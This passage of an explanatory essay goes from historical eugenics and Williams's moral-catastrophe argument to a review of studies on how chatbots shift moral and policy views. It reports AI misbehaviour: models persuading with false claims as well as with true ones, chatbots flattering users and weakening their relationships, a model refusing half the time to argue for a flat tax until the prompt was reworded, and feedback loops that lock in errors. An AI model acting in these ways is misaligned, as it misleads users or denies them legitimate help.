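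People who reject the aim but accept screening out a fatal disease have to explain why parents may not also choose a higher predicted IQ. They can answer that avoiding the disease spares a child suffering, while ranking embryos by intelligence treats some people as more worth having. That answer is harder to apply to conditions such as autism, which Nucleus also screens for. In the 1920s, Laughlin also had different aims from most parents today. He wanted to change the population and save public money, while they are thinking of one child. The failure of the old genetics therefore does not settle whether embryo selection is wrong.

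### Williams's argument about the present

People know that they disagree about embryo selection, but the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing some grave wrong that most of us do not recognize. Nearly every earlier society did so, he says, and most were confident in their values. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

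He adds an argument from probability. Suppose we are 95 percent sure that each of 15 practices, such as how we imprison people or treat animals, is not a moral catastrophe. If the judgments are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one is a catastrophe.

This result depends heavily on the 15 judgments being independent. The chance of a catastrophe is only 5 percent if they all rest on the same moral outlook and are right or wrong together, but 75 percent if at most one of the 15 could be a catastrophe. Williams thinks the true figure is probably higher than his example suggests, partly because many possible errors exclude each other. For instance, we might be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both. The 95 percent confidence in each practice is also only an illustration. At 99 percent,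 still assuming independence, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 14 percent.

Williams acknowledges that the argument will not persuade someone who denies objective moral truths or thinks innocent mistakes are always excused. He also accepts that some generation may eventually get its values right. Another objection is that he uses present values to identify past errors, so the historical evidence is only as good as those values. But if present values are badly wrong, his conclusion is still true.

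The six American cases give his argument only limited support. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean something like the serious victimization of a million people a year. American programs sterilized more than 60,000 people over several decades, which was a terrible wrong but far below that scale. His historical argument relies much more on slavery, conquest and the oppression of women.

Williams does not think we can protect ourselves by guarding against each possible error, because many issues have dangers on both sides. A country can fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster moral and scientific progress, and institutions that can change course easily. He criticizes the Eighteenth Amendment because it required a supermajority to undo Prohibition, even though later legislators would know more about its effects. He prefers laws that expire unless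 people who have lived under them vote to keep them. Automatic expiry would have helped remove old sterilization statutes that voters had forgotten, but it can also let a good law lapse through neglect. Williams concedes that extreme measures taken for progress might need reversing too.

### Measuring overcorrection

An overcorrection is a reversal that goes far enough to cause measurable harm. Almost any large reversal hurts someone, so it is useful to compare the harm it causes with the harm it removes. Comparing the new policy only with the old one is not enough, as these invented figures show.

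| Policy | People the old practice still harms each year | People the reversal harms each year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate reversal | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Full reversal | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The full reversal is better than no reversal, so its supporters can truthfully say it helped. But the last step, from moderate to full reversal, spared 10 people and harmed 25 others. Researchers have to measure each step separately to detect an overcorrection.

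The opioid case comes closest to allowing this. Studies of dose reduction suggest that cutting the doses of patients who already depended on the drugs did harm, even when the cuts were gradual. Starting fewer patients on opioids was a separate step and may still have been right. A single count of overdose deaths would combine the effects of both steps and leave out pain, which death certificates do not record.

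An early comparison will also make the opioid reversal look worse than it is, because most of the benefit comes later. It would make the repeal of Prohibition look better than it was, because poisonings from bad liquor could fall quickly, while some of the damage from heavier drinking would take decades to show.

Hindsight can push a correction too far. Legislators who think a disaster was easy to foresee may write rules against risks that were worth taking, and doctors who expect to be judged in hindsight may refuse difficult patients.

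Ross Cheit fears that courts have overcorrected since the day-care trials and now disbelieve children too readily. To test this, researchers would need to know how many innocent people the new interview rules have kept out of prison and how many abusers the rules have helped escape conviction. Courts record acquittals and dropped charges, but they seldom learn which of those defendants were guilty.

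## Norms spread by AI: experiments and observed use

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some ask for moral advice. Nobody has shown that chatbots have produced a moral consensus across a whole society. But researchers have tested some of the conditions that helped earlier mistakes spread and last, including reliance on a common source, loss of independent judgment, and resistance to change.

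### Can a chatbot change someone's moral outlook?

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) made two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model of the kind used in chatbots. One gave deontological advice, which treats some acts as wrong whatever good they do. The other gave utilitarian advice, which favors whatever has the best overall consequences. The team ran two experiments with these models, registering both designs in advance.

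In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the models, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks later, everyone judged the dilemmas a third time without help.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject the act. The standard formulas for separating the two inclinations are

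U = (share of acts rejected when the outlooks agree) − (share rejected when they conflict)

D = (share rejected when they conflict) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of ten acts when the outlooks agree and six of ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score U of 0.3 and a deontological score D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

Each model raised the score it was meant to raise and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

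| Gap between the groups | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The gaps shrank by about 41 and 26 percent in two weeks, so Lyu and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the decay slight and think people had deeply internalized the arguments. The final test also reused the dilemmas people had discussed with the model, so some may simply have remembered their answers. But the lasting difference shows that the conversations did more than make people agree on the spot.

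The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that used no model. The deontological model raised people's deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group and lowered their utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, on subjects such as abortion, guns, vaccination and the interrogation of terrorism suspects.

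People who became more deontological were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and agreed less with 10 of them. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. The resistance did not favor the political left or right, since it applied to both gun restrictions and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking a moral rule feel safer leaving the law as it is.

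These policy results are less certain than the change in moral outlook. They are indirect effects, which combine the model's effect on moral outlook with the relation between outlook and policy views. The experiment randomly assigned which model each person used, but not how deontological each person was, so something else about the more deontological participants may explain part of their opposition. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not firmly establish, that a conversation about invented dilemmas can affect views on real policies.

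### How long persuasion lasts

Unlike Lyu's team, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI system or a person.

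The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers by about 7.

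Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. This is worrying for moral questions that depend on a factual premise, as the case for sterilization did.

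Most of the persuasion had worn off when the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not clearly different from zero. The extra willingness to donate was no longer detectable. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than Lyu's two weeks.

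A single conversation therefore looks unlikely to create a lasting conviction. Repeated conversations might, but nobody has tested that over months. Participants in the experiments were paid to discuss a subject, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas an uninterested voter might leave after one message.

Averages can also hide how unevenly people respond. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments in which people repeatedly reported their beliefs while working with AI, found that many reports did not change at all, while a smaller number changed a lot. A large change among a few people is not enough to create a consensus, because most people need to agree.

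### Agreeing without judging

Chatbots could produce something like an information cascade if users accept a verdict without weighing the reasons for it. Agreement among thousands of users would then provide little evidence beyond the chatbot's original answer.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how AI advice affects moral judgments. People rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI, but AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas changed their judgments just as much. In another study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that users defer when an answer seems good enough. Users could therefore also defer to a mistaken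 answer that seems plausible.

Reasons mattered more in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas with 165 participants in Russia. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard the answer from what they believed was an AI system, though a human assistant was playing recordings in a robotic voice. The recordings gave either a verdict alone or a verdict with a sentence or two of moral philosophy.

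The version with philosophy swayed people about as much as the six actors did, and considerably more than the bare verdict. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why reasons helped in one but not the other. Participants in the Russian experiment also answered aloud, so some may have gone along to avoid awkwardness.

People are wary of moral advice from AI, especially when it is utilitarian, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trust human advisors more. But its participants moved their judgments toward the AI advice, particularly when it was deontological. Surveys of trust may therefore underestimate the advice's influence.

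### What the models favor

Chatbot advice could push many people in the same direction only if the chatbots lean the same way. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested 21 models from six companies on 116 short scenarios that a national sample of Americans had already rated. Each scenario describes someone breaking a moral or social rule, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong the behavior was from 0 to 4.

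The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as the Americans did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The biggest gap was on loyalty. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the American ratings than smaller ones from the same company.

The models also differed by company. OpenAI's models formed a distinct group, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average. The comparison relies on one survey published in 2015, so some of the gap may reflect changes in American opinion since then. It also can't show whether the differences came from the initial training text or later training.

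*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more ordinary problems, using 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit about careers, friendships and relationships. GPT-4o identified the main value behind each dilemma's two options, and the researchers sorted these values into four broad groups. Three models from different companies then had to pick an option. A value's winning rate is how often a model chose it over a competing value, averaged across the other three groups.

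All three models chose benevolence and connection least often. They chose exploration and growth over these values across the whole collection, and the difference was statistically significant in nearly every forum. If many people followed such advice, more of them might leave a town or a difficult friendship instead of staying.

However, the study did not compare the models' choices with what people would have advised. People who post about a friendship are often unhappy in it, so human advisors might also have told them to leave. The models also had to pick one option without explanation, whereas a real chatbot can ask questions or suggest a compromise. The agreement among the three models is still a reason not to treat a second chatbot's answer as an independent opinion.

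### The lock-in hypothesis

Influence can also run from users to models, because companies train models on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the resulting feedback loop could entrench a false belief in a whole population. People's views shape the model, the model repeats those views to people, and people take the repetition as new evidence.

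In one mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly measures it, with random errors that average out to zero. An AI model collects everyone's current beliefs and sends back a combined estimate. People add this to their own evidence without realizing that it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI model then collects these overconfident beliefs in the next round, and the error compounds.

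Let N be the number of people plus the one AI model. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the model's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If 100 people each start with one unit of confidence and both weights are 0.1, the AI model gathers 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each person gets back 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit, so the old confidence returns at full strength. With both weights at 0.2, it returns four times as strong on every round trip. New measurements arrive at a steady pace and can't keep up with this growth, so people's early errors become permanent. With both weights at 0.05, only a quarter of the confidence returns, and new evidence gradually outweighs it.

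Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI model averages its 100 users, giving each a weight of 0.01, the left side equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger. They also leave out conversations between people, fact-checking and anything the AI model learns from other sources.

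The mathematics concerns a question with a correct answer. It describes how people might come to share a mistake about a factual premise, such as how often patients become addicted. For a dispute about values, it can show at most how people might come to agree, not that they would be wrong.

The team also simulated members of the public with 100 copies of a small language model. Each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

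Some evidence suggests that chatbots and individual users influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. The finding may not extend to consensus, because these users are not typical and a private delusion is nearly the opposite of a shared belief.

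There may also be a technical remedy. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training models to give less weight to reports that repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop with simulated people, the training reduced the resulting errors by about 65 to 91 percent on average, depending on the model and the measure.

### Falling diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with closely related ideas on neighboring branches. They counted diversity as high when two ideas picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of ideas most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

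If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The researchers then checked whether the trend turned downward when a new model version came out, since each version had learned from more recent human writing. On the main measure, it did at all three updates they could study.

The pattern was weaker when the team followed the most active users individually. All six versions of that analysis pointed toward less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Something else might also have changed around the time of an update. The team calls the evidence preliminary and says it does not know what caused the drops.

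Even a clear drop in diversity would not show that users had come to agree, because the measure records which ideas people mention, not which side they take. If everyone started asking about abortion, diversity would fall even if they disagreed about it as sharply as before.

### Rival models and flattering answers

Kirgis's results suggest that switching between different companies' chatbots can change the moral advice a person gets. However, competition does not guarantee variety, because companies may train their models on similar data and users may reward the same habits in each chatbot.

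Chatbots' flattery could prevent a consensus, because two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could each become more convinced of being right. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues tested 11 chatbots, which endorsed users' actions nearly 50 percent more often than people did, according to the Bulgarian news site 24chasa.bg. In an experiment with more than 1,000 volunteers, those who received flattering answers became surer that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. They also trusted the flattering chatbots more.

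A chatbot that flatters users about their quarrels can still favor one view when they have no firm opinion. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns of "manufactured consensus" from chatbots that speak in a single voice and proposes systems that present several perspectives instead.

### Speed, hidden dissent and entrenchment

In a day, a company can change the advice its chatbot gives to millions of people, whereas American states took years to pass their sterilization laws. But Hackenburg's follow-up found only a small effect remaining after several months, which suggests that people's views change much more slowly than the advice does. Fast adoption also has not been shown to be a warning sign of error.

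Chatbots could help or hurt people who hold unpopular views. A doctor could privately raise doubts with a chatbot that would be risky to mention to colleagues, but colleagues with the same doubts would not learn that anyone shared them. A single confident answer may also hide disagreement. In a study in which chatbots chose which of two patients should get a kidney, they almost never admitted indecision, while people often did, according to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026).

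Companies also decide which positions a model will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, during preparation for its experiment, one OpenAI model refused half the time to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". The model complied every time after the researchers softened the wording. The experiment found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that merely labeling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect in earlier research.

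Chatbots may also reinforce existing laws. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a news summary, reports that six chatbots supported an existing policy about 70 percent of the time, but supported the same trade-off only about 34 percent of the time when it was presented as new. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which models favored inaction in moral dilemmas. A chatbot with these biases in 1930 would have tended to defend sterilization in states that already had a sterilization law and oppose it in states that did not. Such biases could slow the adoption of mistaken laws but also delay their repeal.

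A company can correct a model much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and could both raise and lower belief in them. But telling the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to mislead, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs they had created.

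That remedy works only if the company knows what is accurate. In 1925, many experts would have told a company that feeblemindedness was hereditary. A quick correction also requires that someone notice the error and that the company be willing to act on it. Legislators have to repeal a law in public, whereas a company can change a model's moral advice, for better or worse, without most users knowing.

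Better evidence on whether AI can create a moral consensus would require studying ordinary use over a long period. With their consent, a company could give randomly chosen users a model whose answers reflect slightly different moral views, then survey them for a year. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Because people talk to one another, researchers would also need to compare whole communities to find out whether a change in individual users had spread.
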